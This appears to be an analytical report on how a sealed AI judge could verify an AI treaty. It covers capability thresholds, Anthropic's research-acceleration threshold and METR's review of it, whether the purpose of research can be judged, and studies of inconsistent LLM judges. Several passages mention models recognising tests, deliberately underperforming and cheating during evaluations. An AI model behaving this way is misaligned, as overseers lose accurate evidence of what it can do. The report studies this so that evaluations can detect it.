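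A trial with volunteers measures more directly how much a model helps. For example, 100 novices might attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon, half with a search engine and half with the model. If 10 of the 50 using the search engine succeed and 20 of the 50 using the model do, the model has doubled the success rate, but with groups this small the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points. The judge can do this arithmetic, but it can't decide whether a 20-point gain is "substantial" unless the parties have set a figure. It also can't recruit volunteers inside a sealed environment, so the inspected state would have to run the trial and deposit the results.

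Such trials are also getting harder to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and its time records were unreliable for people running several AI agents at once. It concluded that the data were very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025. A weapons trial could also struggle to find a comparison group willing and able to work without AI.

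### Why a failed test proves little

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Repetition alone can change a result. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The model is then close to reliable for a user who can recognise the successful attempt, but a judge that allowed it only one attempt would probably record a failure.

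Extra training has less predictable effects. Among models trained on filtered data, one caught up after a little further training, while others still did badly after thousands of times as much. An evaluator who stops training early can therefore reach the wrong conclusion, and nobody knows in advance whether a new model will catch up quickly.

An inspector with a small budget may also badly underestimate what a model's owners can do with it. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loosely estimates that AI companies put 10,000 times as much compute into using their models as outsiders do, and so get much more out of the same model.

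A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that the model is able to do it, but failing doesn't show that it is unable to, because it might succeed under other conditions. More attempts reduce the uncertainty only for the conditions tested. If the model fails 300 independent attempts, its success rate with that prompt and those tools is probably below 1%, but a better prompt might raise it to 50%.

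Treaty drafters can make this question answerable by specifying how much effort goes into testing the model, as well as the score that counts as crossing the threshold. An annex would list the tools, number of attempts, compute budget and amount of extra training, and the judge would report whether the model reached that score under those terms. The judge could do the testing and training itself, since it would have the weights. The annex would need regular updates, because a test that gets the best performance from a model in 2026 will understate what people can do with the same model in 2028.

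Testing may not keep up with AI capabilities. MIRI wrote in 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier AI development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is that once models score near the top of a test, it no longer shows further progress.

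### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation works best when the model is trying to do well. Some models can recognise tests, and a model may also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI found with Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that Claude models recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than Anthropic believes.

The danger in judging a capability threshold is wrongly finding that a model hasn't crossed it, but the judge can look for signs of this error. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back strategically, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results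 weren't misleading. A sealed judge could check such answers against the training records, which would also show whether the state had trained its model to fail the tests in the annex.

This method works only if the judge can read the model's reasoning, so a capability clause would work better alongside a ban on designs that make that reasoning unreadable. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work. If the judge finds signs that a model held back, it can learn almost nothing from a low score, and the question should require it to answer "inconclusive".

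### Which words a judge could apply

Developers have written their own thresholds for several years, but treaty negotiators would have to add a lot to the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, covers help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research.

| Anthropic's wording | Could a judge apply it as written? |
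|---|---|
| "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Yes, by checking the qualifications of the people in a trial |
| "significantly help" | No, until the parties fix the size of the gain and what the comparison group may use |
| "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Partly, by comparing the model's work with a specialist's on agreed tasks |
| "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" | Yes, from salaries and computing costs |
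| "double the rate of progress" | Yes, once the parties agree on an index and a baseline |
| "observe or expect" | "Observe" with the same index; "expect" only from forecasts in the file |
| "plausible" | No, because it sets no probability |

Anthropic's footnotes make the weapons wording easier to apply. In the clause on novel weapons, the "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise need might mean hundreds. A model's help is measured against a world that has only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed year, that help would seem to shrink as everyone gained access to better models.

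Changing a few words can move a model from one side of a threshold to the other. The novel weapons clause in Anthropic's voluntary policy once covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic replaced this with "functionally substitute", and found that its models might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. Neither party to a treaty should be able to change a threshold alone, as a company can in its own voluntary policy.

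Anthropic concedes that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Its proposals for legislation avoid this problem by applying duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

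### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The first serious public dispute about a capability threshold came in 2026, over whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research enough to trigger the company's policy. The worry behind the threshold is that using AI to improve AI could bring on every other danger very quickly.

Either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the company observes or expects the rate of improvement in AI capabilities to double. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling,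 so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to achieve this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast, because growth in training compute supplies the rest of the progress. Finding them also takes experiments, which need compute as well as people. If people and compute matter equally, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about 10 times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. If a judge asked staff whether AI had doubled their output, they could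 therefore say yes long before the company reached the threshold.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It criticised the survey's small sample, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated it fully.

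Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated.

On 5 November, METR published two documents after examining Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models.

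METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It relied on an index that combines many benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

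In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even so, most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

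Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe this risk to investors. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner explains that the last two statements are compatible because the one on 9 November concerns a single model and the one on 10 November concerns the company's whole research effort.

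### What a sealed judge could have answered

A judge would have had to consider separately whether progress had doubled and whether the company expected it to double. The answers below use the rule proposed for compute, under which the judge says "yes" or "no" only if the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the limit.

| Date | Main evidence | Has progress doubled? | Does Anthropic expect it to? |
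|---|---|---|---|
| August | Private figures that imply 1.97 | "No" if the parties treat the formula's result as exact, otherwise "inconclusive" | Depends on forecasts in the file |
| 5 November | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | "Inconclusive" | Depends on forecasts in the file |
| 10 November | The company's own determination | "Inconclusive" | "Yes" |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the public can't check the conclusions. A sealed judge could have used all of that evidence and released only a one-word answer. But METR had read the redacted material too. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so better access would not have made METR's answer definite.

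A better-drafted question would specify the index, the baseline period and the list of models in an annex. The list must include unreleased models, because Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The baseline must come from a time before AI contributed much, or the faster progress that AI has already caused will make later acceleration look smaller. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, and a model can improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on open-ended ones.

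The judge would struggle most to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI, because it would have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which no log records. States might do better to drop the causal condition and limit the pace of progress whatever its cause. But a state could then break the limit just by buying more chips.

"Expect" is useful because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. But the word doesn't specify a period. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anyone who thinks AI will eventually transform research expects a doubling at some point, so without a date the threshold might already apply to many developers.

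A duty that depends on a state's own expectations also gives the state a reason not to write them down. The treaty could require each state to deposit a forecast every quarter, calculated by an agreed method from its recent results and planned training runs. The judge would then check the calculation and answer a question such as "Does the forecast deposited on 1 July 2028 show progress reaching twice the baseline rate before 1 January 2029?" A badly wrong forecast wouldn't be a breach unless the state had left out results it was required to include.

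### A limit set well below the danger

When an ability is hard to measure, the usual solution is a proxy test that the judge can run, with a limit set well below the level that would cause concern. Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds could trigger lighter duties.

The size of the margin depends on how wrong the test could be. For example, experts might agree that a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 80%, and that better prompts and tools could add 10 points to the score the judge measures. On a test of 400 questions, chance can shift the score by about 5 points. The limit should then be 80 − 10 − 5, or 65%. If inspections are six months apart, the margin should also cover the progress a developer could make between them.

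A margin would have settled the Anthropic case sooner. If the limit had been 1.4 times the earlier rate instead of 2, METR's whole interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have been above it, and the answer would have been a clear "yes". At 1.5, the limit would have matched the lower end of the interval. The parties would still have had to agree on a method, since some analyses gave 1.1. A lower limit would also have caused more false alarms. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration of late 2025, and progress in an unusually good year could exceed a low limit without any automation.

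Capability scores have no gap like the one between weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium, because models improve continuously and almost every frontier model will eventually reach any fixed score. Many harmless models would therefore cross a low limit. The parties might accept this if crossing it led only to closer testing, but a state would be much less willing to stop a valuable project because of a score that is only a proxy for danger.

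### Who has to prove what

The parties can also choose which side loses when the evidence is unclear by how they word the question. Asking "Do the files show that this model can help a novice build a weapon?" puts the burden of proof on the accuser, so weak testing protects the inspected state. Asking instead whether the files rule this out puts the burden on the inspected state, which then has to test thoroughly if it wants to continue.

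The same evidence can produce opposite results depending on the burden of proof. On METR's reading of the August figures, nobody could have shown that Anthropic had crossed its threshold or ruled it out. If a breach had to be proved, the company would have carried on, but if a breach had to be ruled out, it would have had to apply the stricter protections in July.

Anthropic's policy already uses a version of this approach. It recommends that developers who reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause catastrophic harm. MIRI mentions a similar requirement, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that airlines and makers of medical devices commonly have to provide. This would be difficult for a sealed judge because it would have to grade an argument as well as examine the model. Anthropic warns that one party's idea of a good risk assessment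 may be very different from another's.

Negotiators can reduce that discretion by listing what counts as proof:

> Do the files State A deposited show that it ran every test in Annex 4 on this model, with at least the elicitation effort stated there, and that the model scored below 65% on each? Answer "yes" only if they show all of this and contain no sign that the model held back. Otherwise answer "no".

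Missing or ambiguous evidence produces a "no", so this question doesn't need an "inconclusive" verdict. A "no" means that the restrictions apply until State A supplies better evidence. It doesn't mean that the model is dangerous or that State A has broken the treaty. The treaty should state this, so that neither government can present the verdict as proof of a weapons programme.

The burden can also become impossible to meet, because testers will find it harder to rule out serious abilities as models improve. The duty will then become a ban on the most capable models. MIRI would welcome that, but a government that agreed to testing might feel tricked. Applying the duty only to models above a compute limit would exempt small projects, but would miss a small model with a dangerous speciality.

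## Can a judge rule on what research or use is for?

Compute, network designs, training data and test scores leave traces that a judge can examine, but a purpose may not. Some obligations that states are likely to want depend on purpose. Examples are a ban on research meant to advance dangerous capabilities, with an exemption for safety work, and a ban on using AI for offensive cyber operations.

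### What MIRI's agreement would restrict

MIRI's proposed agreement restricts research as well as compute, because a better training method lets a developer do more under the same FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year.

Article VIII of the agreement covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make verification harder. It lists better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Safety research has no separate exemption. An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted work into a "controlled"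 class, which states monitor and report, and a "banned" class. It would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could move it.

Most of this wording depends on what the research would do, and less on why anyone does it.

| Wording in Article VIII | Depends on | What a judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| "would significantly increase model capabilities" | Future effect | A forecast, or a test once the method exists |
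| "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds" | Purpose | Evidence of why the engineers chose the method |
| "focused on specific applications" | Subject | The project's data and tests |
| "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" | Effect | A trial of the method on a general-purpose model |
| "more performant or more efficient AI chips" | Effect | The design and an agreed measure of efficiency |

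Once a method exists, a judge could measure its effect by training two small models, one with the method and one without. Before then, the judge can only forecast the effect, and it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

Article IX relies mostly on people to find violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work near them, and the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. The Research Controls division could also track where such people work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

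### How the chemical weapons treaty handles intent

Chlorine purifies drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. Under the official text published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, every toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

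The criterion doesn't go out of date, because it automatically covers new poisons. It also leaves industry alone, which matters because the chemical treaty obliges its members to encourage peaceful chemistry as well as give up weapons, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

Inspectors could do little with a test of intent alone, so the chemical treaty adds lists and quantities. Its three schedules rank chemicals by how much legitimate use they have, from nerve agents, which have almost none, to industrial chemicals that factories make in bulk. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Much of an inspector's work is therefore comparing stocks and records with what the state declared. Quantities are also evidence of intent. For example,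 an inspector would have reason to question a water company that uses 10 tonnes of chlorine a month but stores 5,000. The biological treaty has no such lists and no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

Even this arrangement leaves room for argument over tear gas. Police may use it against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. There was some controversy over whether the general purpose criterion applied to tear gas at all. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued from the treaty's text that it did. The purpose of using tear gas is at least easy to observe, because it depends on who fires the canister and where.

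AI research has no good equivalent of the tonne. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett which found that engineers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A small experiment is therefore no sign of a harmless purpose. A large experiment is some evidence of its purpose, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and a team that pays to test its method on a big model probably hopes to use it there.

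### One experiment with two purposes

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether ordinary safety training removes a bad behavior that researchers have planted in a model. It needs 200 small models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 5 billion tokens. By the formula 6 × *P* × *D*, that takes 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per model and 6×10²¹ in total. To save money, the team develops a training method that needs 40% less compute. A product team at the same company writes the same code to make the next flagship model cheaper to train.

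Under a treaty that bans capabilities research and exempts safety work, the first team has complied and the second has not, even though their files have identical hashes. Both teams' work affects the other state's security equally, since a 40% saving lets anyone who has the method train as if a FLOP limit were 1.67 times higher. At a threefold improvement per year, that equals between five and six months of progress.

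A judge would have to look beyond the code, and an evidence file can contain a good deal about motive.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The research plan | The question the team said it was asking | Its writers knew that a judge might read it |
| Staff messages | Why people preferred one method to another | Colleagues disagree, exaggerate and joke |
| Funding | Which department paid, and what it asked for | One budget can serve both aims |
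| Measurements | Whether anyone tested for safety at all | Adding a token safety test is cheap |
| What happened next | Whether the method went into the flagship | Someone else may have made that decision later |

The last row is usually the best evidence. If the safety team's method turns up in the flagship model's training code six months later, the wording of the original plan matters much less. But finding the method there shows only that somebody found it useful, and the safety team may have been sincere.

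Some evidence of purpose never gets into the file, such as a conversation in a corridor, a reason that a manager kept private, or a use that the government hasn't thought of yet. Assuming that the file is genuine and complete doesn't help much, because an engineer can write a memo on the stated date without meaning it. Large projects also have several purposes at once. The engineer may want to publish, the company to cut costs and the ministry to keep up with a rival, and a clause about "intent" doesn't specify whose intent counts.

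AI agents may make the purpose of research easier to judge, because they work from written instructions that a judge could read. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The person giving the instructions can still lie about the purpose.

### "About cybersecurity" and "for offensive operations"

Purpose is just as hard to establish when a state uses a finished model. Scher and Thiergart consider a classifier that one country builds and the other must run on everything its models read and write. The classifier would output only "permitted" or "not permitted". They think a rule such as "no inputs/outputs about cybersecurity" may be easier to enforce than one against inputs and outputs "used for offensive cyber operations".

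The first rule is about the text the classifier examines, and the second is about what somebody does with that text afterwards, possibly on another computer. If a model finds a flaw in a router's software, the manufacturer can use the answer to repair the router and an intelligence agency can use it to break in. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) cites automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a network to find its weak points, as an example of an ability that helps both defenders and attackers.

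Stated purposes aren't much help either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a request to search cloud storage for files that look like passwords, extract them and delete the audit logs. Adding an openly malicious introduction changed the stated intent but not the technical content, so the framework rates the content. Experts score how far an answer would carry out an attack, how much harm could follow, how complex the task is, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. The last two scores indirectly estimate purpose. Legitimate users rarely need to steal passwords and wipe the logs, so the judge can infer a probable motive from the request itself, which it can't do for the router.

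Scher and Thiergart think that a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious operation takes many queries. Even if it recognises only 1% of forbidden queries, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 1,000 such queries, provided that its misses are independent. This reasoning works for a ban on a whole subject. It doesn't work for a ban on offensive use if the attacker's queries look like a defender's, because the classifier would then miss all of them for the same reason. False alarms are also a problem, since a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless query in 10,000 would flag about 100,000 a day on a service that handles a billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could check flagged text on isolated machines, but a committee couldn't read that much.

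Negotiators can sometimes replace a test of purpose with a test of a documented fact. For cyber operations, a good test would be whether the model tried to break into any system whose owner had not agreed in writing. The judge could then distinguish a penetration test from an unauthorized intrusion without examining motives. This test would miss a state that buys the same kind of router its rival uses and practises breaking into it at home.

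### Banning the subject whatever the purpose

Under a subject ban, a judge doesn't have to rule on intent. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) uses that treaty to illustrate how much it helps arms control when states can tell what is banned from everything else. That is harder with general-purpose AI models, because an army and a bank can use the same one.

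The ban also stops legitimate work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list and defined it largely by what the software does. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), the definition in practice covers almost anything from intrusion detection to vulnerability scanners, and possibly ordinary programmers' debugging tools.

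A ban on AI research by subject would have the same fault. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to such a ban. Its *Article VIII* restricts changes to the methods for creating frontier models if those changes would improve the models' capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications. Both teams' 40% saving would fall under it. *Article II* gives a judge one fairly clear test by defining "methods" to include anything that changes a model's weights and exclude techniques, such as prompting, that don't.

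A milder version bans an effect rather than a motive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that a slowdown could allow further training that makes models safer, for example by making them harder to trick, if it doesn't increase their capabilities much. A judge could then compare two sets of test scores instead of ruling on motive, though capabilities are hard to measure. Developers would also lose safety methods that make models more useful.

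### Licensing the project and checking the match

Under a licensing system, a team would describe its project in advance, and a board with members from both states would decide whether to allow it. The board would consider the purpose once, when it could still ask questions and set conditions. The judge would then only have to compare the records with the licence.

Scher discusses a similar scheme, in which high-risk organisations register their research plans before starting. It would mainly prevent accidental violations, but would also leave cheats with fewer excuses. If forbidden research took place, either the authorities had misclassified the plan or somebody had evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation. Clinical trials already need similar approval. Scher acknowledges that such reviews are slow, but thinks automation could make them much faster.

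The safety team's licence might allow up to 200 models of no more than 1 billion weights, cap the total at 5×10²¹ FLOP, and forbid anyone to use the new method elsewhere. The verdict question could then be:

> Do the files State A deposited show that project 41 met every condition of its licence? Answer "yes" if they show that it did, "no" if they show that it broke any condition, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

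The judge can check the first two conditions by counting. The third is harder, because an engineer can rewrite a method from memory in different code, and the judge would have to recognise it. MIRI's proposal would help by having inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. An unfamiliar method in such a run would be a violation regardless of who invented it or why. Scher considers this review especially valuable, because a secret project with a few chips would want a large, monitored cluster to make full use of its discoveries. The judge would still have to decide when a variation on an approved method counts as a new method.

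Licensing moves the difficult judgment to the board without making it easier. Its members have to forecast what a project might lead to, but research often produces results nobody planned. The treaty would need a quick way to amend licences and a safe way to report accidental discoveries, which MIRI's Article IX provides for. Applications also reveal research ideas to a rival. A sealed judge could screen them first and send the board only the doubtful ones, though those would often contain the most interesting ideas.

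### Leaving purpose to human inspectors

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would let American and Chinese inspectors enter each other's leading AI companies, read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question employees. The scale is manageable, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000. Forty interviewers who each saw one person per working day could meet all of them twice a year.

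An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, compare two colleagues' accounts and notice when nobody on a supposed safety project can explain how it relates to safety. A judge that reads a fixed file can only compare the accounts, and only if both are in writing. But people can rehearse a story, and Scher notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. An American and a Chinese inspector may well draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

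The main objection is that the inspectors would learn the secrets that a sealed judge is supposed to protect. AI Frontiers replies that companies leak and that rival governments can already bribe insiders or hack in. This argument is reasonable for commercial laboratories but much weaker for military projects, where purpose matters most and a state is least likely to let foreigners move around freely.

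The two methods can be combined. The judge would read everything and could give one of two answers about each project, "consistent with its licence" or "interview the staff". Human inspectors would then interview only the staff of flagged projects and wouldn't need to read anyone's files. Their questions would be worse than if they had read the files, because they would know only the project's licence and that something in its records had looked odd.

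## How much does a verdict depend on the wording and on the judge?

The licence for project 41 forbids anyone to use the safety team's new training method elsewhere. Suppose an engineer describes the method in a conference talk. The evidence file can show that the talk took place, but whether it broke the licence depends on how the judge reads "use". Two judges with the same file could reach different verdicts, and the same judge could reach a different verdict if the question were worded slightly differently.

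### Vague, ambiguous and conflicting clauses

A vague word has clear cases and a grey area around them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can argue about a bicycle or a toy car. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions the ambulance, which is a vehicle in ordinary speech but probably not one the rule was meant to keep out.

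Hart doubted that careful drafting could remove the grey area. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his two reasons, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Drafters don't know which new cases will come up and haven't decided what they would want in them. A council that banned vehicles decades ago had not thought about delivery robots, and its members may never have agreed whether they wanted quiet or safety. Negotiators who define a "training run" today have the same difficulty with a future model that keeps adjusting its weights while people use it.

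An ambiguous clause has two distinct meanings. A duty to report "training runs and tests above 10²⁴ FLOP" could cover every test or only those above the threshold. Clauses can also conflict even when each is clear. One might order a state to repair a security flaw within 14 days, while another forbids the further training this requires until inspectors approve it, which takes 30 days.

A sealed judge could answer "inconclusive" in all these cases, but only if it detects the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that language models tend to give a single answer to an open question of meaning.

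### Three judges with one rulebook

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested whether a long rulebook makes AI judges agree. They used OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated requests that set two reasonable aims against each other, such as one for a sales claim with no caveats. Then they gave three AI judges the whole Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models, and asked whether each answer complied.

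Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem with 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about half if each had found problems at random at its own rate. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for pure chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the resulting course because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out established science broke the duty to be accurate. The same dispute could arise under a treaty that requires "accurate" declarations if a state declared all but one of its training runs. No judge was always the strictest, so the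 parties couldn't correct for a judge's severity by adjusting its verdicts.

The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures overstate disagreement on routine cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used ordinary conversations. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models to judge whether the chatbot's replies obeyed each one. On 20 of the rules, the five judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. On the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in more than 85%. But unanimity among five is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer in only 13% of cases, all five would agree only about half the time.

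The gap can be much wider when a question involves values. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract became profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference.

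Models can also agree too easily. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. All 29 agreed, within a set tolerance, wherever the marking regulation prescribed what to do. Where it didn't specify how much to deduct for missing the decisive legal citation, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's range. If two states disagreed over a treaty in the same way, the models' agreement would look like strong independent support for one side.

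### The same question in other words

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked language models five legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times, and found that their answers varied considerably with the phrasing. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 138 invented insurance disputes in *Prompting from the bench*. In each, the model had to decide whether a policy covered a loss, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand a term in the policy. They asked each question in nine ways, for instance replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", or asking whether the person was *not* covered.

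Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes, with the question worded nine ways. A model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. Adding a "not" to the question changed one large model's rate of "covered" answers by 44 percentage points.

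About 1,300 Americans also answered, for comparison. Even with the phrasing that suited it best and a cut-off tuned to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of the disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and the paint leaked through the floor. The policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

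These results are now weak evidence about leading judges. The models were old, most had had little training beyond predicting text, and the test used the first word of each answer, which left no room for reasoning. Newer tests show smaller effects:

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) | The instructions to one judge, on 300 conversations | It kept 92% of its verdicts; different judges agreed on 77–90% |
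| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) | The wording of ten moral dilemmas, for five frontier models | Each model kept at least nine of its ten verdicts |
| *JudgeSense* (2026) | The wording of the instructions on 880 items, for 25 judges | Agreement fell on all four tasks, by a meaningful amount on two |

Ten dilemmas can show only that large shifts have become uncommon. *JudgeSense* is the most careful of the three because it measured how often each judge gave different answers to an identical prompt, and didn't attribute those differences to wording. It found that size didn't predict stability within a family of models. The judges were least stable when they had to place answers on a scale, which is another reason to ask for "yes" or "no" instead of a grade.

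### The same judge asked twice

A model can give different answers to the same question. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard cases to three leading models 20 times each at that setting. The cases came from American appeals in which one judge had dissented. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

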